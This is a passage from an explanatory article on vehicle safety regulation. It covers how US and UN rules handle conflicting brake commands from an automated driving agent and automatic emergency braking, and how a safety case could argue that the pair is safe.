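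FMVSS 127 doesn't specify which system takes priority when both can brake. Its tests allow cruise control, including adaptive cruise control, to be on in any available setting. A car must therefore avoid the obstacle even with a simple driving agent running, but it can pass whichever system does the braking. The standard has no test conditions for agents that also steer, and the car approaches the obstacle in a straight line. A designer can therefore choose any arbitration rule that passes these tests, including one that would fail during a lane change.

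### When software is the driver

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which UNECE describes as "in primary control of the vehicle" when activated. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to United Nations treaty records. A later amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

This regulation makes the driving system itself responsible for emergency braking. The online encyclopedia entry *Collision avoidance features*, on WordDisk, quotes its main clauses. The system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and it performs an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent. A collision counts as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² can't avoid it.

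At 20 m/s, a car braking at 5 m/s² takes 40 m to stop. In the running example, the lane-keeping system would therefore reach its emergency threshold at 40 m, 0.6 s before AEB triggers at 28 m. If both systems work, the driving system should brake first and AEB should need to add little braking. These clauses don't specify whether a separate AEB system must stay on as a backup, or which command the brakes should follow if the driving system has missed the obstacle. The designer has to decide both and justify the decisions to the approval authority.

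Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a US proposal of 26 June 2026 to amend FMVSS 135 for cars that no human will ever drive. The proposal would remove the requirement for a brake pedal but keep the existing stopping distances. Onboard systems would have to control the brakes, and testers would measure the stopping distance from the moment the driving software sends its electronic command.

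The proposal addresses whether the brakes work when commanded but doesn't specify which of two commands they should follow. It doesn't exempt these cars from FMVSS 127, which covers passenger cars and makes no exception for automated ones. But some of the standard's tests can't be run in a car without pedals, because the tester has to release the accelerator or press the brake. A forward collision warning is also of little use without a driver. To resolve these problems, NHTSA would have to adapt the tests or exempt such cars.

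NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* adds that the agency is separately developing performance requirements for automated vehicles in real driving situations. A rule on conflicting brake commands would fit more naturally in those requirements.

### Who must show that the combination is safe

Regulation 171 requires the carmaker to document in detail, before the car goes on sale, how the driver-assistance system interacts with other systems, which system has priority, and when one suppresses another. The approval authority audits those documents alongside tests on tracks and public roads. The carmaker must then monitor the system in use.

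That monitoring could miss much of the evidence of conflicts. The regulation defines a "safety-critical occurrence" as a collision in which someone needs medical help or a device such as an air bag deploys. A needless emergency stop that causes no crash falls outside the definition. A manufacturer that wants to know how often the two systems disagree has to record much more than serious crashes.

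American carmakers certify that their cars meet each standard, but neither FMVSS 127 nor FMVSS 135 requires a separate argument that the agent and AEB work safely together. NHTSA had proposed a voluntary programme for automated vehicles, AV STEP, with independent assessors and public reporting. It withdrew the proposal in June 2026 because few companies were likely to take part, according to Crowell & Moring. The agency can still investigate defects and oversee recalls, but usually after the cars are on the road.

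According to a UN paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a retrained driving network counts as a new version and needs fresh validation and assessment before the maker sends it to cars. If the network and AEB can both brake, these checks should cover AEB even if its code hasn't changed, because the retrained network can put AEB into situations that the old one avoided.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The maker states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. This suits two systems with one brake because separate test results for the agent and AEB can't show that they work together. A safety case for the pair might include these claims:

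| Claim | Useful evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes follow a safe command when the systems disagree | Joint tests of each unsafe pair of commands | A pair the analysts overlooked |
| AEB still works while the agent steers and accelerates | Track tests with the agent driving | AEB mistakes the agent's inputs for a driver's |
| The systems seldom miss the same hazard | Records of each system's misses, compared scene by scene | Shared sensors, software or chips |
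| AEB seldom brakes needlessly | Long road tests with both systems on | A software update that changes either system |
| The car drives safely after an override | Tests that continue after AEB releases the brakes | Chattering |

Some of these claims take a lot of driving to support. In the earlier illustration, AEB did more good than harm in a robotaxi only if false activations occurred less than once every 140,000 miles. To show this with 95% confidence, the maker would need about 420,000 miles without a false activation. Ten test cars each driving 100 miles a day would take 14 months, while a fleet of 1,000 would take less than a week. A small company would probably have to rely more on replaying recorded sensor data.

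The maker also chooses the argument and most of the evidence, so a reviewer has to check whether the evidence supports the argument. In 2018, for example, Uber and Volvo's reasons for not running their systems together didn't show that the car was safe without AEB. A good safety case would have needed separate evidence of that, such as tests showing that Uber's agent could make the emergency stops Volvo's system would have made.
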